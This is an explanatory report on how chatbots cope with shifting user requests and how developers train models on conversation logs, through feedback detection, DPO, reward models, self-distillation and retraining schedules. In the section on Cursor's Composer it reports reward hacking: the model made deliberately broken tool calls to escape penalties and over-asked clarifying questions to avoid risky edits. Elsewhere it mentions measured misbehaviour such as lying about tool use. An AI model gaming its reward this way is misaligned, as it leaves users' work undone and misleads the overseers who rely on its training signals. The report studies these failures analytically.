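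An error in the experiment could also explain the results. If a program had paired the mismatched model's answers with the wrong requests, for example, the oracle would have won nearly every time, however similar the two groups were. This is only a guess based on the pattern of results, with no direct evidence of a mistake. In May 2026, the public repository for the study's code, Seegmiller and Preum's *lens* (2026), contained only a placeholder, so outsiders couldn't check the code for errors.

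A simple control would be to train two models on different random samples from the same user group and have GPT-4o compare them. Each should win about as often as the other. Seegmiller and Preum measured MAUVE on random samples but didn't compare models trained on them. Until someone runs this control, the results for user groups and places are weak evidence of how much worse a real chatbot would do, and the small penalty over time is more believable.

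### Would frontier models suffer as much?

Each model in LENS learned to follow instructions from at most 10,000 examples. Developers of the most capable chatbots use far more varied data, so their models should receive fewer unfamiliar requests when their users change. Seegmiller and Preum say the problem is greatest for smaller models with a dedicated group of users. A bank that fine-tuned a small model on questions from its business customers and then opened it to the public would be in roughly the situation they tested.

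OpenAI has more direct evidence about large models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They measured how often the replies showed any of 19 kinds of misbehaviour, such as making up facts or hiding uncertainty, and compared the rates with those in current ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates differed by a factor of about three on average.

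A factor of three is not much after two to three years of changing requests, especially as some kinds of misbehaviour are thousands of times as common as others. The errors in predictions from WildChat were less than twice as large as those from OpenAI's own recent conversations. But for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as lying about using tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains few conversations in which a model uses tools or works through a long task. The study suggests that old requests still predict a model's behaviour fairly well in ordinary chats but poorly in new uses, although it measured misbehaviour rather than the quality of answers.

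Frontier models still get some easy questions wrong, and small changes to a question can affect whether they answer it correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 simple questions and three variants of each, with different names, word order or visual details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. It answered all four versions correctly four times each for 92.4% of the sets, where a set is a question and its variants. On the same two measures, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

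The variants were about as hard as the original questions. When one of the 12 best models got any version of a question wrong, it usually got only one of the four wrong. If the same is true of everyday requests, a change in how people phrase them would change which ones a frontier model gets wrong but have little effect on its overall error rate.

A change in the kinds of requests could matter more. On the original questions, the 18 models averaged 98% accuracy on mathematics and following procedures but 83% on questions about images. If a chatbot had those error rates, 2% and 17%, and image questions grew from 2% to 7% of its requests, its overall error rate would rise from 2.3% to about 3%. Real error rates should be lower, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong. They also didn't change the models' training data or follow users over time, so they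 found where frontier models are weak but couldn't measure how much drift harms them.

### What can a drift alarm detect?

Developers can watch for distributional shift without running an experiment like LENS. A common alarm is the population stability index, or PSI. If *p*(*k*) is the share of requests of kind *k* in the training data and *q*(*k*) is the share now, then

PSI = sum over all kinds *k* of (*q*(*k*) − *p*(*k*)) × ln(*q*(*k*) / *p*(*k*)).

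For the chatbot whose requests moved from 80% type A and 20% type B to half of each, type A contributes (0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.14 and type B contributes (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.27, so the PSI is about 0.42. ZeroEntropy's *Drift Detection*, a guide from a company that sells search tools, gives the usual rule of thumb that a value above 0.2 indicates a significant shift.

If type B grows by three percentage points a week, the PSI passes 0.2 in the seventh week, when type B has reached 41% of requests. By then, with error rates of 5% on type A and 20% on type B, the overall error rate has risen from 8% to about 11%. The developer has to compare each week's requests with the original training data, because comparing them with the previous week's would give a PSI of less than 0.01 every time and never set off the alarm.

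The published figures for ChatGPT give a more realistic example. Its users' requests changed fairly rapidly between mid-2024 and mid-2025, but the changes across six broad categories add up to a PSI of about 0.24, only just above the alarm threshold.

The PSI depends on how requests are categorized. If people stop asking for help with cover letters and start asking for wedding speeches, the share of writing requests stays the same and so does the PSI. The PSI also barely reflects changes in rare but important requests. If requests for help with cyberattacks double from 0.1% to 0.2% of the total, they add less than 0.001 to the PSI. A new kind of request makes the PSI infinite, because its share of the training data is zero. Developers usually avoid this by adding a small amount to every share or by combining rare categories.

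Even with good categories, the PSI doesn't measure whether answers have got worse. A move from half type A and half type B back to 80/20 also gives 0.42, although the overall error rate falls from 12.5% to 8%. If the right answers change while the mix of requests stays the same, the PSI is zero. MAUVE has the same limitation, which is one reason it could rank user groups as the mildest change in LENS even though their loss rate was twice that for time. To find out whether a shift is harmful, a developer has to judge the model's answers to recent requests or look in the conversation log for signs of what users thought of them.

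## How does a conversation become a training signal?

Suppose a shop manager asks a chatbot for a database query that counts each customer's orders. The model writes one with the command JOIN, which drops every customer who has never ordered anything, and the manager complains that these customers are missing. The query needed LEFT JOIN, which keeps them and gives them a count of zero. To train the model on this exchange, the developer has to recognise the complaint, obtain a better answer and adjust the model's weights so that it is more likely to write LEFT JOIN next time.

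The manager's complaint is implicit feedback, which the developer has to infer from what the user says or does next. A click on a thumbs-down button would have been explicit feedback, a rating the user gives on purpose. Most public research on learning from logs is about implicit feedback, because researchers mainly use WildChat, which contains users' messages but no ratings.

### Filtering the log and removing personal details

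Developers discard much of a log before training on it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a method called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) on WildChat. They removed conversations that weren't in English, had more than ten turns or used the Midjourney template. They also dropped users with more than 100 conversations, who were often running scripts, and users with fewer than three, whose preferences were hard to infer. Finally, they used a language model to pick out the users who gave meaningful feedback.

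These filters also change the mix of requests. For example, the three-conversation minimum removes many newcomers, whom a developer worried about distributional shift would want to keep.

The developer should also remove Maria Keller's name, because a model can memorise its training text and repeat it to someone else. Typically, software searches for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, a language model looks for names, and a placeholder replaces each one. The replacement has to be consistent. If the database has a table called keller_orders, replacing the name only in the complaint would leave it in the training data, and replacing it in only part of the query would break the query. Research papers tend not to discuss this step in detail. In *WILDREWARD*, for example, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) write only that they believe WildChat is properly anonymised.

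### Finding the feedback

Most follow-up messages don't clearly show what the user thought of the previous answer. Satisfied users usually ask for something else or leave. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat. It labelled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

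Other teams have found quite different rates in the same dataset, mainly because they define feedback differently. Jin and colleagues classed 26.5% of all user messages, or about 36% of follow-ups, as new attempts at the same task that included feedback. In one of their examples, a user asks what hoods signify in a fictional world and then asks how its social classes see them. Peng and colleagues would probably have called the second question a neutral follow-up.

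An earlier project, *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used a stricter definition. It gave GPT-4o nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. GPT-4o found at least one of these signs in about 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Its agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. Dissatisfaction was therefore harder to detect, though it was the more common and more useful kind of feedback.

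In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, do the same. With their improved prompt, the model found 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. At these rates, if a log held 1,000 messages with feedback, the model would find about 359 of them and flag about 229 other messages by mistake.

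Its accuracy was 41.6% at deciding whether a message contained feedback, and 55.4% at classifying the message as positive, negative or no feedback. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because merging the positive and negative labels can only turn wrong answers into right ones. The two figures presumably come from separate runs, so neither is very precise. Newer models are likely to do better, and Peng and colleagues found few errors in the positive and negative labels they checked.

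Even a correctly detected reaction can be a misleading training signal. Liu and colleagues found that messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Users also complain when a model correctly refuses.

### Imitating a corrected answer

The simplest way to use the shop manager's complaint is supervised fine-tuning on a corrected answer. The developer gives a model the request, the rejected query and the complaint, and asks it to revise the query. The training example pairs the original request with the revised query and leaves out the complaint, because the next user who makes this request won't have complained first.

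Training lowers a loss. For each word of the revised query, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word after the ones before it. If the model gives LEFT a probability of 0.1 after "FROM customers", the loss on that word is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. If an update to the weights raises the probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.92. The same update should also make LEFT JOIN more likely in answers to similar requests, such as one about pupils and absences.

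Developers should not train a model to imitate logged replies without checking them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate the replies in WildFeedback halved its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 37.9% to 18.9%. In that test, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Some of the WildFeedback replies came from GPT-3.5, which was worse than Qwen3-4B on many of the tests. Users had also expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

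Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps to use what a complaint says, rather than just the fact that the user complained. For each training set they took 20,000 conversations from stored logs and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, sometimes with access to the complaint and sometimes from the request alone. They fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the results. GPT-4 then graded the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by people, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench, which draws on real users' requests. The results for WildChat were:

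| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of the complaints helped on MT-Bench but made both models worse on WildBench than having GPT-4o-mini answer the requests afresh did. The results with LMSYS-Chat-1M were similar, except that Mistral did not improve on MT-Bench.

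Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. The shop manager's case shows how this could happen. The complaint about missing customers points to a real fault in the answer. If the manager had instead replied, "Now just the German ones", the revised query would filter by country, which the original request didn't ask for. Training a model to answer the original request with the revised query would teach it to add conditions that users hadn't asked for. A developer therefore has to separate corrections from new requirements, which is harder than separating complaints from praise.

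### Preference tuning and RLHI

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the form of preference tuning that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), learns from the rejected answer as well as the corrected one. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training started. For each answer, let

*r* = ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the frozen copy).

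If *r*₁ is this log-ratio for the preferred answer and *r*₂ is the log-ratio for the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

loss = −ln σ(β × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The constant β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. With a larger β, a smaller change lowers the loss by the same amount, so the model stays closer to the copy.

At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose training raises *r*₁ to +2 and lowers *r*₂ to −3. The query with LEFT JOIN is now e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected query is about a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the loss is −ln σ(0.1 × 5) = −ln 0.622 = 0.474. The pair's effect on the weights is proportional to σ(−β × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)), which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378.

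The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. If they were −1 and −6, the loss would still be 0.474, so a developer who monitors only the loss would not notice that the corrected query had become less likely than it was before training.

RLHI creates pairs for DPO in two ways. When a user gives feedback, the model uses it to revise its answer, and the revision becomes the preferred answer. When there is no feedback, the model writes 64 answers, and an existing reward model picks the best and the worst. The reward model also gets a short summary of the user's tastes, based on their earlier messages. This second method can use requests that never lead to a complaint, which are the large majority.

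Jin and colleagues filtered the pairs as well as the conversations. They dropped any revision that the reward model scored below the original. They also dropped pairs whose rejected answer was shorter than 1,878 (presumably characters), because short answers tend to come from unclear requests. This rule would have excluded the shop manager's query. The revisions improved the model by 23.4 points in the main evaluation with filtering, and by 2.5 points without it.

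The experiment used stored logs, so the model never interacted with the users whose complaints it learned from. Jin and colleagues didn't want to train on ChatGPT's answers, so they kept WildChat's user messages and had Llama 3.1 8B write new replies. A complaint about ChatGPT's answer may not fit the Llama answer that replaced it. If Llama had used LEFT JOIN, the shop manager's complaint would describe a fault that Llama's query didn't have.

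The main judge was o3, an OpenAI model. It compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones for 100 WildChat users, using a summary of each user's preferences to predict which answer that user would choose. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on revisions that used feedback. The researchers also asked ten people, who weren't the WildChat users either, to judge 50 answers each, and they preferred the trained model to the original 72.6% of the time. In a further test on mathematics and science, average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the feedback there came from simulated users who pointed out the first wrong step in a solution.

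Most of the improvement in the main test didn't depend on what users had said. Jin and colleagues ran a version in which the model rewrote its answers from scratch, without seeing its first attempt or the feedback, and that version won 46.3% of comparisons. So about 14 points of the 19.5-point improvement came from rewriting, filtering and preference tuning, and about six from the feedback. On AlpacaEval the two versions scored almost the same, 34.7% without feedback and 35.2% with it.

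WildFeedback had similar results a year earlier. Shi and colleagues built 20,281 preference pairs from stored WildChat conversations, using GPT-4o or the model being trained to write answers that fitted the users' stated preferences. For comparison, they took requests from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset, had the same models write new answers, and had GPT-4o pick the better ones without any input from users. Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, rose from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval after training with GPT-4o's WildFeedback answers, and to 32.5% with its UltraFeedback answers. WildFeedback scored higher in five of six such comparisons, by one to four points. The two datasets also contain different requests, so the users' feedback may not account for all of that difference.

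For a developer worried about distributional shift, the requests in a log may therefore be more useful than the reactions. They show what people currently ask, and another model can write or rank the answers. However, this works best when that model is better than the one being trained. For the company with the strongest model, users' reactions are one of the few sources of information not already in the model.

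### Training a reward model

A user's complaint applies directly to only one request. A reward model trained on many such reactions can predict how users would react to answers nobody has rated, including those the chatbot writes later in training. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model called WildReward on about 186,000 reactions from stored WildChat logs.

They sorted the reactions into four levels: outright rejection (1), correction of an error (2), engaged follow-up (3) and clear satisfaction (4). The shop manager's complaint would be a 2. They left out most neutral messages but relabelled about 12,300 as positive, because a similar message within two turns had expressed approval. For any answer, the reward model estimates three probabilities: that the user's reaction would be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The answer's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities.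 If the estimates for the faulty query were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the query would score 2.3.

WildReward compares fairly well with reward models trained on answers that people or other models had ranked. Its eight-billion-parameter version chose the better of two answers 69.7% of the time on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test designed to detect reward models that favour style over accuracy. The best of the eight conventional models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, an older test, WildReward scored 86.0%, and seven of the eight conventional models scored higher, up to 95.1%.

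A few mislabelled reactions can make a model much worse at judging refusals. Before training, Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find users who had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected the labels in 572 cases, or about 0.3% of the data. They trained the smaller, four-billion-parameter WildReward with and without this step. With the corrections, it preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without them. The version trained without corrections was better at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests (97.0%, compared with 72.0%), which suggests that it had learned to score refusals lower whether or not they were justified.

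Peng and colleagues lacked the computing power for full reinforcement learning with WildReward, so they used online DPO, a related method that needs less computation. During training, Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight answers to each request, and the answers WildReward scored highest and lowest became a preference pair. These pairs are on-policy data, meaning the answers come from the current version of the model being trained. The 20,000 requests came from a public instruction dataset rather than users' conversations.

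The model's average score on six standard tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. The tests included mathematics problems with known answers and two sets of open-ended questions scored by AI judges, where the gains were largest. None of the tests involved users. With ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, the average reached 60.4, so some of the gain came from using a reward model trained on users' reactions.

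When Llama wrote all its answers before training began, the average reached only 58.6. Peng and colleagues think that as the model changed during training, the stored answers stopped resembling what it would write. Their comparison isn't quite fair, because the model wrote only four answers per request in the stored version, which narrows the gap between the best and worst answers. But if they are right, a developer can reuse old requests more safely than old answers.

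### Distilling lessons from past interactions

A score for a whole answer doesn't show which part was wrong. Distillation trains one model to match another's probabilities word by word, but it usually needs a stronger model as the teacher. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead use the same model as its own teacher, which is given the user's complaint before it evaluates the original answer.

Suppose the model gave JOIN a probability of 0.8 when it wrote the faulty query, but would give it 0.2 after reading the complaint. The training signal for that word is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so training makes JOIN less likely. The probability of SELECT, at the start of the query, hardly changes, so its signal is close to zero. If the follow-up is an unrelated question, the signal is close to zero for every word, so the developer may not need a separate detector to find the feedback.

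Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 stored WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for containing user feedback. The model improved slightly on all five tests. Its AlpacaEval score, for example, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on a random sample of WildChat conversations raised that score only to 50.7% and slightly lowered the score on difficult technical questions. Selecting conversations with feedback therefore helped, though less than it did in RLHI. The researchers also showed that a model could learn one user's tastes within about 50 exchanges, but that user was simulated by another language model.

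*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns each user reply into a score and, where possible, a written hint. A judge model rates the reply as good, bad or neutral several times, and the most common rating becomes the score. "Thanks, looks good" would yield only a positive score. The shop manager's complaint would yield a negative score and a hint such as "include customers with no orders", which the teacher reads. The model adapted to a user's preferences after about ten sessions, but these users were simulated too.

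Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, collect lessons from many interactions before changing the weights. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model in use interacts with its surroundings and records what happened.
2. It reads the records one at a time and writes down general lessons, adding to those it already has.
3. A copy of the model that can read the lessons acts as the teacher, and training moves the model without them towards the teacher's word-by-word probabilities.

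After the third step, the model no longer needs the lessons in its context, and the improved version collects the next set of records. A lesson from the shop manager's conversation might be to keep items with a count of zero when counting by group.

Dong and colleagues tested this on two small text games, not on conversations. In Frozen Lake, the model had to cross a three-by-three grid without falling into either of two holes, and in Sokoban it had to push a box onto a target. It had to discover the rules from the game's responses. The pass rate was the share of new maps it completed. No people took part, and no judge was needed because the game determined whether the model had won.

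In Sokoban, a four-billion-parameter model started with a pass rate of 7.5%. Putting raw records in its context raised the rate to 10.9%, and putting written lessons there raised it to 18.2%. Training the lessons into the weights raised it to 21.4%, but training on the raw records gave only 7.8%. In Frozen Lake, a smaller model's pass rate rose from 7.3% to 31.1% with lessons from its own games, but only to 22.7% with lessons from a larger model's games. The smaller model still followed unrelated instructions about as well as before, whereas training it to copy the teacher's answers caused clear forgetting.

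The game results suggest that summarising experience before training on it is worthwhile, but chatbot logs are very different from games. A game responds to every move and has fixed rules, while most users don't react to an answer at all, and what a model learns from one user may be wrong for the next.

Extra information can also make the teacher misleading. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) reports a talk by Ronak Malde, whose company, Trajectory, sells systems that learn from use. Suppose a user can't log in, and the teacher is given a hint that their login token has expired. The model may learn to state the cause without investigating. To prevent this, Malde's team uses another model to rewrite the hint as advice to search the logs. Similarly, a teacher given information about Maria Keller might favour a query that adds her by name. Malde also reports that the method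 became unstable with a 120-billion-parameter model on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls. The model hesitated more and more because the teacher kept favouring corrections to a course the model had already taken.

### Tests with real users

RLHI, WildReward and Online Experiential Learning do not establish whether users of a deployed chatbot would notice an improvement. Cursor's system is an exception, since it learns from its users' reactions and tests new versions on them. Malde said his company still collects data from use, trains in offline batches and then uploads the new model.

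*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer support agent trained by reinforcement learning, with human operators' replies as references. In an experiment designed to last eight days, the researchers randomly assigned customers to this agent or to the company's existing scripted bot, which produced about 17,500 conversations for each. The new agent handled 80.8% of conversations automatically, compared with 63.3% for the old bot, and 21.9% of its customers got in touch again within 24 hours, compared with 25.6%. Customers' average satisfaction rating was slightly lower with the new agent, so a developer who looked only at ratings would have kept the old bot. Because the old bot followed fixed scripts, the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from that of switching to a language model.

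## Does frequent retraining keep a model reliable?

Models can improve under frequent retraining, but there is little evidence that the frequency itself helps. Anthropic, Cursor and Meta have each described repeatedly retraining a model on reactions to its latest version, but none of their accounts compares more frequent retraining with less frequent retraining. Each new version also risks breaking something that worked before.

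### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

Anthropic was retraining a chatbot about once a week by 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. Crowdworkers talked to the chatbot and chose between two replies at each step. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the chatbot with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers then talked to the new chatbot, and the researchers added their choices to the data for the next round.

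This schedule was meant to give the reward model better replies to learn from, not to keep up with changing requests. The reward model had seen few very good replies, so its scores were least reliable for the kind of replies that training pushed the chatbot towards. Each improved chatbot gave the crowdworkers better replies to compare. To check that this helped, Bai and colleagues trained two chatbots with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first learned only from comparisons of early models' replies. For the second, two-thirds of the comparisons involved better replies, which came from the retrained chatbots or from picking the best of several attempts. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot.

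In each round, Bai and colleagues trained a new model on the old and new data together instead of further training the previous week's model. This takes more computation, but it keeps one week's data from replacing what the model learned from earlier weeks. They also kept several versions in use at once, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies less varied, and less varied replies make poorer training data.

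### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, much faster and trains it on interactions with real users instead of hired ones. Software in the editor records how programmers respond to Composer, and Cursor converts billions of tokens (words or parts of words) of these interactions into reward signals. It then adjusts all the model's weights and runs the new version through several tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours.

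Jackson and colleagues say the main reason for this speed is to keep the data on-policy, meaning that it comes from the version being trained. Reinforcement learning estimates which changes to a model would raise its reward, and the estimate is only right for the version that produced the data. Suppose the old version of Composer answers a certain kind of vague request with an edit 80% of the time and a question 20%, while the new version edits 40% of the time and asks 60%. A log of 100 answers from the old version would contain about 80 edits, twice as many as the new version would make.

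The weighting method for covariate shift works here too, with a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for each edit and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for each question. But 20 questions then represent 60, so a few unusual ones can distort the result. The problem is much worse for long answers, because the weight for a whole answer is the product of the weights for its words. If the new version gives each of 200 words 1.02 times the probability the old version did, the answer's weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52.

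Cursor first used this approach on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

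0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Each cycle of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and ignored far fewer.

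Cursor's short cycle mainly provides fresh answers from its latest model. It also provides fresh requests, but what programmers ask for probably changes little in five hours. A developer with a good reward model could get on-policy answers without releasing a new model, as in the WildReward experiment. Cursor can't do this as easily because its rewards come from what users do with the answers.

Jackson and colleagues tested Composer 1.5 on users who let Cursor choose a model for them. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a 10% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would fall to about 9.7%. The gains are small but worthwhile, though Jackson and colleagues don't report how many users took part or how uncertain the figures are.

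These results don't show that fresh data caused the improvement, which could have come from having a large amount of feedback from real users. To test whether freshness matters, Cursor could train two copies of Composer with the same reward and the same number of conversations, releasing an update to one every five hours and to the other every week.

Meta's experience suggests that less frequent retraining can work too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new version, Meta rebuilt part of the training data from the most recent traffic. It released eight versions between July 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks, and compared each with a baseline on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement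 depth. Engagement isn't the same as helpfulness, but instruction following also improved over the project, from 59.2% to 84.8%.

The eighth version failed to beat the baseline even though it had passed Meta's tests before release. A week-long trial on users can catch such failures, but Cursor could release 33 versions in that time. It can't try each one for a week before releasing the next, so it has to rely more on automated tests.

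### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned at least two ways to raise its reward without doing better work, a problem called reward hacking. One arose because Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. Suppose a task earns +1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. Trying gives an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call removes the example from the data and avoids the penalty. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting them as negative examples.

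In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and code it never wrote couldn't lower its score. Some of these questions are desirable, since a good programmer also asks about an ambiguous request. But the reward never began to penalise excessive questions, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

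Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from a live product, but also more likely to be caught, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. In a simulation, a model that cheats only gets a higher score. The argument is reasonable for programming, where bad answers often fail visibly. But users' annoyance corrects the model only if the reward reflects it, and in both of Cursor's cases the reward left out the behaviour that would have annoyed them. The short retraining cycle also means that both a new hack and its fix can reach all users within hours.

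### How much recent data should a developer use?

Training on only the newest conversations keeps the data current but leaves fewer examples to learn from. A simple formula shows the trade-off. Suppose a developer trains on the last *W* days of conversations and receives *n* useful examples a day. If the error rate rises by δ for each day that the data are out of date, and the average example is *W*/2 days old, staleness costs about δ*W*/2. A small sample also adds random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If σ measures how noisy each example is, the total cost is

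*C*(*W*) = δ*W*/2 + σ/√(*nW*).

The cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

δ/2 − σ/(2√*n* × *W*^(3/2)) = 0, so *W* = (σ²/(*n*δ²))^(1/3).

With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 a day and *n* = 10,000 examples a day, the best window is 100^(1/3), or about 4.6 days. For a rare kind of request with only 100 examples a day, it is about 22 days, and using the 4.6-day window instead would raise the error by about half. A developer therefore shouldn't necessarily use the same window for every kind of request. One training run can combine a month of questions about an uncommon language with a few days of questions about email.

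The formula can also account for how often the model is retrained. If each version stays in use for *T* days, its data are on average *T*/2 days older during use than at release, which adds δ*T*/2 to the error. The table gives the total error in percentage points for two rates of change, using 10,000 examples a day and the best window in each case.

| Time between releases | Fast change (δ = 0.001) | Slow change (δ = 0.0001) |
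|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 1 day | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 7 days | 1.05 | 0.36 |
| 30 days | 2.20 | 0.47 |
| 90 days | 5.20 | 0.77 |

The slow rate is probably closer to the truth for a general chatbot. ChatGPT's mix of topics changed by about 0.4 percentage points a week between 2024 and 2025. If the growing topics had error rates 15 points higher than the shrinking ones, the same gap as between types B and A, the overall error rate would rise by 0.06 points a week, or, as a fraction, a little under 0.0001 a day. In that case, moving from monthly releases to five-hour ones would lower the error rate by only 0.15 points, and a single bad release could easily raise it by more than that.

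These numbers are only an illustration. The formula assumes that requests change steadily, that examples are independent and that the model learns nothing from data outside the window. Real requests can change suddenly, and one busy user may supply hundreds of similar examples. The noise in users' reactions is also hard to estimate. If σ were three times as large, the best window would be about twice as long.

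OpenAI faced a similar choice when it selected conversations for testing new models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of request and smooth out seasonal changes. They later concluded that using only the most recent conversations might have been better. For many kinds of misbehaviour, rates varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it. However, OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, so changing requests may not explain all of the variation.

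### Forgetting

Retraining a model on recent conversations can make it worse at tasks those conversations didn't include, because even a few update steps can change weights it also uses for those tasks. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies in which repeated training on new instructions damaged models' reasoning, reading comprehension and ability to follow instructions.

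How much a model forgets depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They compared supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own correct answers. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested each on unrelated tasks. At the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning substantially reduced them.

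Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original answers. They measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For example, suppose a model answers the shop manager's request with a faulty JOIN 40% of the time, LEFT JOIN 50% of the time and an equally correct nested query 10% of the time. Training could improve it in either of these ways:

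| | JOIN (wrong) | LEFT JOIN (right) | Nested query (right) | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| Keeps its usual style | 2% | 82% | 16% | 0.90 |
| Copies another style | 2% | 2% | 96% | 2.58 |

Both trained models are right 98% of the time, but the one that copies another style has moved much further from the original. Reinforcement learning tends to change the model less because it reinforces correct answers that the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards the style of the example answers.

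A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the example answers to keep the KL divergence as low as possible. The choice of answers therefore seems to matter more than the training algorithm. KL divergence is a convenient measure for developers because they can calculate it on new conversations without having kept any old data.

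Newer methods are designed to give the same protection without a separate reward signal. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a model as its own teacher, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did, but show the teacher an example answer instead of a user's complaint. One model trained this way learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a more direct test of on-policy data. A model that corrected its own current answers learned more about programming and forgot less than one that copied answers its teacher had written beforehand.

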